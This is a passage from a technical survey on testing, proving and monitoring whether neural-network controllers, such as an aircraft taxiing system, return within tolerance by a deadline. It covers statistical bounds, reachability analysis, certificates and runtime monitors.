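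The most easily misread result is a series of tests with no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. Suppose an improved TaxiNet passes all 300 of 300 tests. The engineers can say with 95% confidence that it fails in at most 3/300, or 1%, of such situations. If its true failure rate were 2%, it would pass all 300 tests only about 0.2% of the time. With one failure among the 300 tests, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

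Showing that failures are rare takes many test runs. To support a claim of at most one failure in a million runs with 95% confidence, the engineers would need about three million runs without a failure. At 30 seconds each, those runs would add up to 25,000 hours of simulated taxiing.

The bound also requires engineers to draw the tests independently from a fixed distribution, so it doesn't apply to an active search, which deliberately concentrates on likely failures. When Fremont and colleagues applied cross-entropy sampling to one retrained version for about 1,200 runs, the sampler ended up placing about 79% of the starts between 1,400 and 1,600 m. The share of failures among such tests is a poor estimate of the failure rate over the whole runway. If engineers fix each failure and repeat the same tests until all of them pass, they need fresh tests to calculate the bound, because they have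 tuned the system to the old ones.

### A network that positions a magnet

In the levitating-magnet benchmark from the competition that Khandait and colleagues report, the controller is a neural network. The reference position Ref changes during the run, and each sudden change leaves the magnet outside the tolerance of 0.005 + 0.03 |Ref|. Under the formula given earlier, within two seconds the magnet must start a period of at least one second inside the tolerance. A more lenient version replaces 0.03 with 0.04, which widens the tolerance from 0.095 to 0.125 when Ref is 3.

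Each test is a reference signal with values between 1 and 3. In the free format, each team chooses how to describe the signal, as long as jumps are at least 3 seconds apart. In the fixed format, the signal has three constant stretches, so three numbers define a test. Every tool had ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each. The table gives the number of attempts that found a violation, with the average number of simulations in those attempts in brackets.

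| Method | Standard, free | Standard, fixed | Lenient, free | Lenient, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 10 (39) | 10 (277) | 0 | 4 (358) |
| ARIsTEO | 3 (25) | 10 (129) | 0 | 1 (305) |
| ATheNA | 10 (198) | 10 (53) | – | – |
| ForeSee | 10 (73) | 10 (127) | 9 (326) | 5 (809) |
| GLLMPro | – | 10 (158) | – | 10 (170) |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | 10 (367) | 10 (76) | 0 | 0 |

ARIsTEO searches a fast approximation of the system for failures, then checks them on the original. ATheNA combines robustness with a hint from an engineer, which in this case was to keep the reference low at 20 seconds. ForeSee chooses which part of the formula to target before it optimises. GLLMPro gives the language model GPT-5 the requirement and the robustness of earlier tests, and asks it for new tests. The organisers carried over the Ψ-TaLiRo results from 2025. Those results come from Bayesian optimisation, which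 fits a statistical model to earlier results and uses it to choose the next test.

The network clearly doesn't meet the standard requirement, since random sampling found a violation in every attempt. In the free format, random sampling also needed fewer simulations than most of the guided tools. ATheNA's hint seems to have helped in the fixed format, where it cut the average to 53 simulations, but not in the free format.

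Guidance made more difference with the lenient requirement, which the network violates less often. In the fixed format, GLLMPro was the only tool to succeed in all ten attempts. However, GPT-5 received the benchmark's original signal names, and earlier competition reports are public, so it may have drawn on training data about the benchmark. Ψ-TaLiRo was at a disadvantage because it had to split its 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for the same model. The organisers' validation program didn't confirm the magnet results of ARIsTEO and ATheNA.

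The lenient requirement in the free format shows how little random tests rule out when they find no violation. Random sampling found none in ten attempts of 1,500 simulations each, 15,000 in all. By the 3/n rule, at most 0.02% of signals drawn in that way lead to a violation. Yet ForeSee found a violation in nine of its ten attempts, after 326 simulations on average. The two methods may have used different descriptions of the signals, which would make the comparison less exact, but violations certainly exist. The 0.02% bound would give little assurance if the reference signals used in practice resembled the ones ForeSee found.

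Part-X, another method in Ψ-TaLiRo, estimates what share of the possible tests leads to a violation. For the standard requirement, its 95% bounds are 48% and 88% in the free format, and 0% and 14% in the fixed one. The free-format estimate is hard to reconcile with the other results. Random sampling took 39 simulations on average to find a violation, which suggests a share of about 2.6%. If half of all tests failed, it would have taken about two. Part-X joined its reference points with a smooth curve, so it may have searched a different set of signals. Khandait and colleagues don't analyse the bounds in depth.

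### From the simulator to a real track

All of these results come from simulation. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) tests how well simulation results carry over to a real car. The researchers built a detailed digital copy of a test track in California and simulated a self-driving car turning right while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. Three numbers defined each test: when the pedestrian starts, how far they walk before hesitating and how long they hesitate. The researchers then repeated selected tests on the track with a pedestrian dummy.

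Of the tests that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and one ended in a collision. Of those that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were safe on the track. The simulator was a useful guide to which situations were worth testing on the track, but more than a third of its failures didn't recur there. The movements of the car and the pedestrian were similar in the two settings but not identical, and even repeated simulations of the same test differed somewhat. Such differences matter when there is a deadline, because an aircraft that returns after 9.8 seconds in a simulator could easily miss a ten-second deadline on a real runway.

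A system can also move to a place where its camera sees different images. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), Peper, Miao and colleagues propose a way to check whether an earlier result still applies there. They first record how a vision network's estimates differ from the true state in one environment. From these records they calculate a range for the probability of each error, and then the lowest probability of safe behaviour consistent with those ranges. In the new environment, they collect more runs and estimate how likely the error probabilities there are to fall within the same ranges.

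The result contains two probabilities, for example 90% confidence that the system behaves safely in at least 95% of runs in the new environment. If the new images cause different errors, the 95% stays the same and the confidence falls. Peper and colleagues tried this on two simulated tasks. In one, a car has to build up enough momentum to climb a hill, and a network estimates its position from images. The method reliably distinguished environments like the original from those in which the images had changed.

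## Can it be proved that a learned controller always recovers in time?

Engineers can prove that a learned controller always recovers in time if the system is small, they have equations for the machine's motion, and the controller works from a few numbers instead of images. For a camera-based system such as TaxiNet, a proof also needs an assumption about how wrong the network's estimates can be.

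### Following a whole set of states

*Reachability analysis* follows a set of states through time instead of a single run. A tool works through these steps:

1. Take the set of starting states, such as all positions from 3 to 4 m to the right of the centreline.
2. Compute bounds on every command the network can produce for a state in the set, by passing the bounds through the network layer by layer.
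3. Use the equations of motion to compute a new set that contains every state that can come next.
4. Repeat from the new set until the deadline and the holding time have passed.
5. Check whether the sets lie within the tolerance by the deadline and for the whole holding time.

With one sample per second, a deadline of 6 seconds and a holding time of 4 seconds, the proof needs four consecutive sets inside the tolerance, starting no later than second 6. These sets prove formula (4), which accepts any lasting return. Formula (5) requires the first return to last, so the tool must also show that no run enters the tolerance early and leaves again. It can't show this from a set that lies only partly inside the tolerance.

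The computed sets must contain every real state, but they may be larger than necessary, and the excess can grow. In an invented example, an aircraft's only state is its sideways offset p. Each second, the controller moves it 0.4p towards the centreline, so the next offset is p − 0.4p = 0.6p. If the aircraft starts anywhere between 3 and 4 m from the centreline, it is within the 1.5 m tolerance after two seconds and stays there.

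Now suppose a tool bounds the position and the correction separately, without tracking how the correction depends on the position. For positions from 3 to 4 m, the correction lies between 1.2 and 1.6 m. The tool combines the largest position with the smallest correction and gets 4 − 1.2 = 2.8 m. This cannot happen in a real run, because an aircraft at 4 m receives the 1.6 m correction. The same mistake at the lower end gives 3 − 1.6 = 1.4 m, and the tool continues from the range 1.4 to 2.8 m.

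| Second | Real positions (m) | Computed bounds (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 to 4.00 | 3.00 to 4.00 |
| 1 | 1.80 to 2.40 | 1.40 to 2.80 |
| 2 | 1.08 to 1.44 | 0.28 to 2.24 |
| 3 | 0.65 to 0.86 | −0.62 to 2.13 |
| 4 | 0.39 to 0.52 | −1.47 to 2.37 |
| 5 | 0.23 to 0.31 | −2.42 to 2.96 |
| 6 | 0.14 to 0.19 | −3.60 to 3.93 |

The real range shrinks by 40% each second, while the computed range widens by 40%. Its upper bound never falls below 2.13 m, so the tool can't prove recovery, even though it happens in every run.

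One remedy is to split the starting range. If the tool treats four quarter-metre pieces separately, the bounds for each piece lie within the tolerance from second 3 to second 6, and the proof succeeds. But splitting each of six state variables into four would give 4,096 pieces.

Another remedy is to track how the command depends on the position. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) does this with *Taylor models*, each of which is a polynomial together with an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. In the example, the polynomial is 0.6p after one second and 0.36p after two, so the bounds match the real positions exactly. A real network doesn't compute exactly 0.4p, so the interval has to cover the difference, and these intervals can add up over a long run.

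Sasaki and colleagues report on four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, applied to 12 benchmarks. One benchmark is the cart and pole described earlier, which has a true recovery requirement but a state of only four numbers.

### Which starting states allow a recovery at all?

Reachability analysis can also run backwards from a formula to find every state from which some sequence of commands could satisfy it. No controller can meet the requirement from a state outside this set.

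*Signal Temporal Logic Evaluation and Synthesis Using Deep Reachability Analysis* (Choi, Pant and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated vehicle that moves in a plane, with two state variables for position and two for velocity. In one mission, the vehicle must reach either of two waypoints and stay there for 5 seconds, avoid an obstacle and visit a goal. The waypoint requirement has the same structure as formula (4).

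A standard numerical method took 39.5 seconds to compute the set of states from which a ten-second mission is possible. Choi and colleagues trained a neural network on results from that method, and the network took 0.038 seconds, not counting the time needed to produce the training data. During training, they penalised the network for including states from which the mission is impossible.

In a test with 100 random starting states, the vehicle could complete the mission from every state inside the network's set and from none outside it. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, this result is compatible with an error rate of up to 3%. The network thus gives a fast estimate, and the slower calculation is closer to a proof. Neither shows that a particular learned controller will find the commands that work. The simulation also had no disturbances such as wind.

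### Certificates

A *certificate* is a function that assigns a number to each state and makes it unnecessary to follow the runs. To prove a timed return, engineers look for a function V that is never negative and falls by at least a fixed amount ε at every step that starts outside the tolerance:

V(next state) ≤ V(state) − ε

If the system spends its first n steps outside, V has fallen by at least nε. Since V can't go below zero, nε is at most V(x₀), where x₀ is the starting state, and so

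n ≤ V(x₀) / ε

For the invented aircraft, V can be the distance from the centreline. Outside the 1.5 m tolerance, each step reduces this distance by more than 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 m. An aircraft that starts at 4 m can spend at most 4/0.6 ≈ 6.7 steps outside, so it is back by second 6. It actually returns at second 2. The bound is loose because the aircraft moves 1.6 m in the first second, while the calculation uses only 0.6 m per step.

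This condition still allows the aircraft to leave the tolerance again. A second condition rules that out by requiring that no step lead from inside the tolerance to outside. The example meets it, since an aircraft at 1.5 m moves to 0.9 m. Together, the two conditions are enough to prove formula (5) for any holding time.

A *barrier certificate* proves something weaker, that the system never enters an unsafe state. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, use a function B with three properties:

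- B is zero or negative at every starting state.
- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- From every state that isn't unsafe, B(next state) ≤ λ B(state), for a constant λ between 0 and 1.

If B starts at or below zero, the third property prevents the system from reaching a state where B is positive. This argument includes no deadline, so an aircraft that never returns to the centreline can still have a valid barrier certificate.

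The certificates that Lv and colleagues repair prove only that the system avoids unsafe states, as do those that Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu check during operation in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025). *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) covers "reach-while-avoid" tasks, in which the system must also reach a goal. If the value of the certificate for such a task falls by a known amount per step, dividing as above gives a deadline. The task doesn't require the system to stay at the goal, so proving a holding time also requires the second condition.

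*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) covers similar tasks for systems with random disturbances. If V falls by ε on average, V(x₀)/ε bounds only the average recovery time, and a single run can take longer.

### How large a system can a certificate cover?

The certificate is often a neural network too. One program trains it, and another searches for a state where the certificate's conditions fail. Any such state goes into the training data, and the two programs repeat the cycle until the second proves that no such state exists or time runs out.

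Henzinger and colleagues measured how long this last search takes for a satellite approaching another. The state has six numbers, three for position and three for velocity. Checking a barrier certificate with two layers of 8 neurons took 50 seconds, and one with four such layers took 253 seconds. For eight layers of 16 neurons, the tool returned no answer within two hours. It rejected a certificate with 16 such layers in 6 seconds, because a single violation is enough.

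The number of state variables matters even more than the size of the network. For six variables, a simple check on a grid with 100 points per variable needs a trillion points, while 100 may be enough along a single run. Henzinger and colleagues therefore check the certificate only near the states that the satellite visits.

At each step, their program computes a region that contains every state the satellite could reach within a set time, given the limits on its thrust. If this region doesn't touch the unsafe states, no further check is needed. If it does, the program looks for the boundary where the certificate's value is zero and checks the conditions there. The certificate is linear within each small piece of the state space, so each piece can be checked quickly. A violation triggers a warning, and a backup controller can take over.

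In tests on 323 runs with random starts, the average check took less than 16 milliseconds, which fits within the 100 milliseconds between the satellite controller's actions. The program also found violations in the eight-layer certificate, which the full search had neither proved nor rejected. For the 16-layer certificate, it raised a warning in 5 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. These warnings were for flaws in the certificate at states the satellite could reach, so they don't mean that the satellite would have entered an unsafe state.

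Warnings are guaranteed to come early enough only if every check finishes within one control interval, and an average check time doesn't establish that. Henzinger and colleagues note that checks can slow down near the certificate's boundary. They also expect the method to work for certificates of convergence, but they haven't tested this. For a recovery requirement, the program would have to look ahead by the deadline plus the holding time. It would also have to account for the controller's actual commands, because a region that allows for every possible thrust includes runs in which the satellite steers the wrong way.

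### Repairing a certificate after deployment

A new obstacle can invalidate a certificate that was correct when the system went into service. Lv and colleagues draw a box around the obstacle and keep the old controller and certificate everywhere else. Inside the box, they first recompute only the last layer of the certificate, which standard optimisation software can do quickly. If that fails, they also adjust the controller there, and as a last resort they retrain both. They then check that the old and new certificates fit together where the system can cross the edge of the box.

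They tested this on two small control problems, a car that has to climb a hill (B1) and a pendulum (B2), with five new obstacles for each. All repairs succeeded. The table gives some of the times in seconds.

| System | Original certificate | Full retraining, first obstacle | Repair, first obstacle | Repair, third obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 617 | 1,516 | 68 | 14 |
| B2 | 685 | 1,310 | 50 | 11 |
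| Car on a hill | 796 | 1,114 | 322 | 29 |
| Pendulum | 1,260 | none within 7,200 | 932 | 86 |

Lv and colleagues report that repair is 17.3 times faster than full retraining where retraining succeeds. It succeeded in only three cases, the first obstacles of B1, B2 and the car, where repair was about 22, 26 and 3.5 times faster. From the second obstacle on, retraining never succeeded within two hours. Later repairs are faster because they can start from an earlier repaired certificate.

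The success of the repair depends on the size of the box. At 60% of the default margin around the obstacle, repair failed for both the car and the pendulum, and at 140% it needed retraining inside the box. The repaired controllers earned 16.2% less reward on average after five obstacles.

Until the repair is finished, the system has no valid proof for its new surroundings, so it has to stop or rely on a backup controller. Even then, the proof covers only avoidance. A detour around a new obstacle may delay the return to the intended path, so timed recovery would have to be proved again separately.

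### Proofs for systems that use a camera

For TaxiNet, step 2 of reachability analysis would have to cover every image the camera could deliver from a given position, and nobody can list those images. Engineers can replace the camera with a trained image generator, as in the emergency-braking study in the previous section, but the proof then covers only images the generator can produce. More often, they leave the images out and assume that the network's estimate is never wrong by more than some bound b.

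The deadline that engineers can prove depends on this bound. If the invented aircraft steers by an estimate that may be off by b, its next offset is at most 0.6p + 0.4b, where p is its current offset. From 4 m, the aircraft is sure to be within 1.5 m after 3 seconds if b is 0.5 m, after 4 seconds if b is 1 m, and after 7 seconds if b is 1.4 m. If b is 1.5 m or more, engineers cannot prove any deadline.

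*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* instead computes which errors the rest of the system can tolerate. The researchers divided TaxiNet's positions and headings into ranges and reduced its steering to left, right and straight on. With perfect estimates, this model was safe. They then allowed any estimates and traced each unsafe state back to those that could lead to it. The remaining sequences of estimates form the weakest assumption under which the aircraft stays safe.

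The result can allow errors that a bound in metres would rule out. Suppose the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 m to the right of the centreline and points between about 12° and 35° further right. The network is allowed to wrongly place the aircraft near the centreline, as long as it identifies the heading, because the controller turns left either way.

With three ranges for position, the computation took 0.08 seconds on a laptop and gave an assumption with 7 states. With 101 ranges, the model of the controller and aircraft had 92,709 states. The computation then took 81.5 seconds and gave an assumption with 301 states. The size of the network didn't matter because the network wasn't part of the model.

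Nobody has proved that the real network meets the assumption, but a runtime monitor can check the sequence of estimates and stop the aircraft when it no longer fits. Stopping can keep the aircraft safe, but it doesn't count as recovery. The researchers used 11,108 images to estimate how often the monitor would stop the aircraft. For both networks they tried, the probability of a stop approached 1 as the run got longer, though more slowly for the more accurate network.

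The study required only that the aircraft stay within the 8 m limit and point within 35° of the centreline's direction, so the assumption guarantees that it stays within those bounds, not that it recovers within a set time. The method could probably handle a deadline too, but the model would need a counter for elapsed time and suitable position ranges. With three ranges, the middle one extends 2.7 m to either side of the centreline, which is too wide to express Boeing's 1.5 m tolerance. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses five ranges for TaxiNet, and the middle one extends 1.6 m.

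### A statistical bound on the error

*Conformal prediction* replaces the assumed bound with one calculated from data. Suppose engineers record the largest estimation error in each of 99 runs and sort these errors from smallest to largest. If a new run comes from the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The chance that it exceeds the 95th smallest recorded value is therefore at most 5%, so engineers can use that value as b.

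A single bound has to cover the worst moment of a run, which makes it large. Engineers could calculate a separate bound for each time step, but they would then have to divide the 5% allowance among the steps. With 30 steps, each gets 1/600, and the method needs at least 599 runs.

Geng and colleagues instead let the bound depend on the state, because errors are often larger in some situations than in others. For example, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* lists error rates for one TaxiNet network. The network recognised an aircraft in the middle range 96.2% of the time, but when the aircraft was in the left-hand range, it wrongly reported the middle range 68.1% of the time.

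Using a separate error bound for each region shortens the recovery time that can be proved. Suppose the error of the invented aircraft's network can reach 1.4 m when the aircraft is more than 2 m from the centreline, but only 0.5 m when it is closer. With 1.4 m as the bound everywhere, the proof guarantees recovery only within 7 seconds, which is too late for a 6-second deadline. With both bounds, it guarantees that the aircraft is within 2 m after 3 seconds and within the tolerance after 4 seconds.

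Geng and colleagues use an optimisation program to choose the regions, then run reachability analysis with a separate error bound for each region. If a computed set extends over several regions, the tool has to follow each case separately, and the number of cases can grow quickly. Geng and colleagues keep the computation manageable by merging cases whose sets overlap, which makes the sets somewhat larger.

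In tests, the method produced significantly smaller sets than bounds that vary only over time, both on a simulated car that climbs a hill using camera images and on a one-tenth-scale racing car that uses laser distance measurements. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies conformal prediction to a simulated taxiing task like TaxiNet's, in which a network sorts images into 15 combinations of position and heading.

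With a statistical bound, "always" becomes "with at least 95% confidence", or whatever level the engineers choose. A higher level requires more runs or a wider bound, and a wider bound means a later deadline. The confidence applies only to runs under the same conditions as the recorded ones.

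## How is the requirement monitored while the system runs?

Tests and proofs are done before a system goes into service. A runtime monitor checks one real run as it happens, so it needs no list of starting states and no knowledge of the network. The difficulty is that someone needs an answer while much of the run is still to come. We assume for now that the aircraft can measure its true distance from the centreline at every sample.

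### Met, violated or undecided

A monitor needs a third verdict besides true and false while a run is unfinished. *Model Predictive Online Monitoring of Dynamical Systems for Nested Signal Temporal Logic* (Han, Li and Yin, 2025) bases the verdicts on every possible continuation of the record so far. The requirement is met if every continuation satisfies the formula, violated if none does, and undecided otherwise.

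On the example run, with its tolerance of 1.5 m, deadline of 6 seconds and holding time of 4, the five formulas get these verdicts:

| | Requirement | Verdict | First certain at |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1) | Inside for the whole run | Violated | Second 0 |
| (2) | Inside for good by the deadline | Violated | Second 12 |
| (3) | Inside again within 6 seconds, whenever outside | Undecided | Never |
| (4) | A lasting stay begins by the deadline | Met | Second 9 |
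| (5) | The first return comes by the deadline and lasts | Violated | Second 5 |

Formula (3) was true of the 15-second recording only because the recording ended. On an endless run, seven consecutive samples outside would refute it, but nothing can confirm it, because a later excursion could still last too long. For a requirement like this, "undecided" means that no violation has occurred so far.

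Formula (4) depends only on what happens up to second 9, so its verdict is certain by then. A violation can't be certain before second 6, because until then the system could still satisfy the formula with a stay that begins at second 6.

Logicians call a requirement a *safety property* if every violation shows in a finite record that no continuation can repair. "Return eventually" is not a safety property, because the system could always still return later. Adding a 6-second deadline makes it one, because no later return can undo the violation at the seventh outside sample. "Safety" is a technical term here, and an aircraft can satisfy formula (3) and still run off the runway during an excursion.

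*Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for formulas in which every inner time interval is bounded. A limited stretch of the signal is enough to show that such a formula is violated, so the monitor can delete older data.

### Keeping the robustness up to date

Two clocks are enough to check the first return after each excursion if only the verdict matters. The first starts when the aircraft leaves the tolerance, and the aircraft violates the requirement if it is still outside when this clock reaches α. The second starts when the aircraft returns, and the aircraft violates the requirement if it leaves again before this clock reaches β. In the example, the second clock starts at second 3 and has reached only 2 seconds when the aircraft leaves again at second 5.

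Computing the robustness takes more memory. For formula (4), a program first finds the smallest margin in each stretch of four samples, which is the robustness of a stay over that stretch. It then takes the largest of these values over the seven permitted starting times. By second 9 all seven values are known. They are −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 and 0.5, so the robustness is 0.5 m. To evaluate the formula from second 1 instead of second 0, the program drops the first value and adds the one for the stay that starts at second 7.

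To avoid searching the whole window each time, the program keeps a list of only the margins that could still become the minimum. When a new margin arrives, the program deletes every earlier margin that is at least as large, because the earlier ones will leave the window first. For example, when the margin of −0.2 m arrives at second 5, the program can delete the 0.3 m and 0.5 m from seconds 3 and 4. Each margin enters the list once and leaves it once, so the average work per sample doesn't depend on the window's length. To track the maximum, the program instead deletes earlier margins that are no larger than the new one.

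The calculation uses at most the last α + β seconds of data, which here is 10 seconds, or ten samples. At 100 samples per second, it would have to store up to 1,000 numbers.

Before second 9, some of the margins are still missing. The program can fill the gaps with the best possible margin, 1.5 m for an aircraft exactly on the centreline, and then with an unlimited negative one. The two results enclose the final robustness of formula (4):

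| After second | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 to 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible (m) | −∞ | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Highest possible (m) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The interval can only narrow, because each sample rules out some continuations. The verdict is certain once the whole interval lies on one side of zero. For formula (5), the interval at second 5 runs from −0.5 to −0.2 m, so the violation is certain, but its exact size isn't known.

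Chalupa and colleagues point out that when a requirement combines different quantities, such as altitude and airspeed, the minimum compares metres with metres per second and has no clear meaning. They suggest first dividing each quantity by its normal operating range.

### A version that looks only at the past

Engineers can also rewrite the formula so that it refers only to recorded data. In an example by Chalupa and colleagues, a signal must settle within 10 time units after a switch turns on and then stay within 0.5 of a constant level for 8 units. Checking this may require data from up to 18 units after the switch turns on. Replacing t with t − 18 throughout the formula delays the verdict by 18 units without changing it, and by then all the necessary data have been recorded.

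The requirement in this example leaves the level unspecified, which signal temporal logic can't express. The best level for a given stretch is halfway between the signal's highest and lowest values, so the robustness is 0.5 minus half the range. After one switch, the signal ranges from 1.75 to 3.0 in the stretch where it varies least. The robustness there is 0.5 − 0.625 = −0.125, so the signal narrowly violates the requirement.

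The past-time formula is simpler, but its verdict comes after a fixed delay. In the taxiing example, the past-time version of formula (5) produces a verdict at second 9, although the violation is certain at second 5.

Chalupa and colleagues tested their monitor on a simulated F-16 with the requirement that whenever the aircraft is below 500 m, it must begin a period of at least 10 seconds at or above 700 m within the next 10 seconds. The simulator produced a sample every 0.033 seconds, so the monitor had to store more than 600 samples. On a laptop, it took an average of 0.21 seconds to process each new sample.

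They consider this too slow for control but fast enough for warnings. That seems optimistic for a continuous flight, because samples arrive about six times faster than the program handles them, so a 33-second run would take about three and a half minutes to check. The program is probably slow largely because it uses a general method that can also handle formulas with an open level. The altitude requirement is written in ordinary signal temporal logic, so the sliding-window calculation would also work for it.

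The same program was fast enough to monitor a simulated delivery drone steered by a neural network. It checked speed, smoothness of motion and distance from obstacles in 0.021 seconds per 0.1-second control step. But checking these requirements takes at most one earlier sample, so they are much easier to monitor than a recovery.

### Too late to help

None of these methods can report a missed deadline before the deadline. In the slow run described earlier, the aircraft starts 4 m from the centreline and is still 1.7 m away at second 6. The verdict on formula (4) stays undecided through second 5 and becomes "violated" at second 6. If engineers chose the deadline to keep the aircraft on the pavement, this verdict comes after the time available for recovery has run out.

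The verdict comes so late because the definition allows any continuation, however unrealistic. If an aircraft is stuck at 4 m, the verdict at second 5 is still "undecided", although the aircraft would have to move 2.5 m sideways within a second to meet the requirement. To raise an alarm earlier, a monitor has to rule out unrealistic continuations.

### Can any steering still meet the requirement?

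The monitor by Han and colleagues uses an equation that gives the machine's next state from its current state and command, together with the limits on the commands. It raises an alarm once no permitted sequence of commands could still satisfy the formula.

Suppose the aircraft can move sideways by at most 0.5 m per second. To be within 1.5 m at second 6, it must be within

1.5 + 0.5 × (6 − k) metres

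of the centreline at second k. The limit is 4.5 m at second 0, 3.5 m at second 2 and 2.0 m at second 5. An aircraft stuck at 4 m exceeds it at second 2, so the alarm comes four seconds before the deadline.

For a general formula, the method computes the sets of recoverable states before the system goes into service, working backwards from the last moment the formula covers. During operation, the monitor only checks whether the current state is in the right set.

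That set also depends on what has happened so far, since an aircraft halfway through a lasting stay has less of it left to complete. The monitor therefore records, for each moment, whether each comparison in the formula was true, false or not yet known. Han and colleagues prove that this record contains everything about the past that affects the verdict, so the monitor can delete the earlier states.

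One published test concerns a heated room. Starting from each of the first ten minutes, the temperature must be between 20 and 25 °C at some point within five minutes. With the heater fully open, a room at x degrees reaches 0.86x + 4.4 degrees a minute later. It can get back to 20 °C in one minute from about 18.1 °C and in two minutes from about 16.0 °C. If the room is at 15 °C with two minutes left, it will miss the deadline. In the example, two temperature curves are identical until minute 13, when one leaves the set of temperatures from which the room can still recover in time and triggers the alarm.

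Another test has the structure of formula (4). A robot that moves at up to 1 m/s along each axis has six seconds to visit one area and to begin a two-second stay in another. The monitor rejected one run at the start, because the robot was too far away, and another at second 4.

Han and colleagues prove that their monitor gives no false alarms and misses no violations. The proof assumes that the equation is exact, that there are no disturbances such as wind, and that the monitor can observe the full state. The advance computation can become very large, because the record of a single comparison over ten samples can take up to 1,024 forms, and the number doubles with each further sample. Han and colleagues say that highly nonlinear systems with long time spans remain difficult.

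A further problem is that a learned controller may not make a recovery that is still possible. In the slow run, the aircraft is within the limit at every sample up to second 5, when it is at exactly 2.0 m. Steering as hard as possible would still bring it back in time, but the controller doesn't do that, and the alarm comes only at second 6. When this kind of alarm sounds, it is too late for even a backup controller to meet the deadline.

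### Predicting what the controller will do

Engineers can predict what this particular controller will do next instead of asking what is possible. A prediction can be wrong, so the monitor has to subtract an error margin. *Conformal prediction*, which Geng and colleagues used to bound a network's estimation errors, can also supply this margin.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, apply it directly to robustness. At a chosen moment in each calibration run, a trained network predicts the rest of the run. The program records the robustness of the predicted run minus that of the real one. A large difference means the prediction was too optimistic.

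With K calibration runs and an allowed error rate δ, the margin is the p-th smallest difference, where

p = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

For 99 runs and a 5% error rate, p = 100 × 0.95 = 95. As with the estimation errors, this works because a new run's difference is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. With fewer than 19 runs, p would be larger than K, so there would be no finite margin.

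For the slow run, suppose that a simple predictor keeps the aircraft's sideways speed constant at its value over the last second, and that the 95th smallest difference is 0.4 m at every second.

| Second | Error (m) | Largest recoverable error (m) | Predicted robustness of (4) (m) | Minus the margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
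| 4 | 2.3 | 2.5 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

At second 3, the aircraft is 2.6 m from the centreline, having moved only 0.4 m closer in the last second. At that speed, it will be 1.4 m away at second 6. That is inside the tolerance, but by less than the margin, so the alarm sounds three seconds before the deadline. The aircraft could still recover from 3.0 m, so a backup controller has time to act.

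The alarm at second 3 means only that the monitor can no longer guarantee success with 95% confidence, not that failure is 95% likely. Each row of the table also has its own 5% chance of error. To keep the total at 5%, engineers would again have to divide it among the checks, allowing 1% for each of the five, which takes at least 99 calibration runs.

### When the calibration runs no longer apply

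The argument about the 100 places depends on the runs being *exchangeable*, meaning that every order is equally likely. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable. If engineers calibrate the monitor in dry weather and use it in rain, or retrain the network after calibrating the monitor, the new run's error may be larger than nearly all the recorded ones. Taking 99 successive moments from one run instead of 99 separate runs also breaks exchangeability, because neighbouring moments resemble each other.

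Even when the assumption is correct, the 5% error rate is an average over all runs. Suppose one run in 20 passes the runway intersection where TaxiNet tends to fail, and the margin is too small in all of those runs but large enough in the rest. The monitor then has exactly the promised error rate, but its guarantee fails on every run that passes the intersection.

Zhao and colleagues widen the margin to allow for changed conditions. They assume a limit ε on the change, for example in *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and the new conditions give to the same event. For this distance, their rule simplifies to

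p = (K + 1)(1 − δ + ε), rounded up.

With 99 runs, a 5% error rate and a change of at most 3%, the margin is the 98th smallest difference instead of the 95th. If the change may be 5% or more, no number of calibration runs gives a finite margin, because 5% of runs under the new conditions could have differences of any size.

The first test used the simulated altitude of an F-16, with artificial noise that had a standard deviation of 3 feet in the 2,000 calibration runs and 3.5 feet in the test runs. The aim was a correct lower bound on robustness in 80% of runs. Because the estimated change between calibration and test was 14.2%, the rule selected the 1,885th smallest difference instead of the 1,601st. Over 50 repetitions, only the wider margin achieved 80%.

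In a second test, five simulated drones flew around 14 obstacles. One drone had to avoid the obstacles and the ground and reach a goal area within 120 time steps. At step 50, the monitor predicted the outcome. The reference speed was 6 in the calibration runs and 5.9 in the test runs. The wider margin again kept the success rate above 80% in most repetitions.

The speed differed by less than 2%, but the estimated change in the prediction errors was 17.2%. At that value, the method can't give a finite margin for any target above 82.8%, so an engineer who wanted 90% would get no guarantee.

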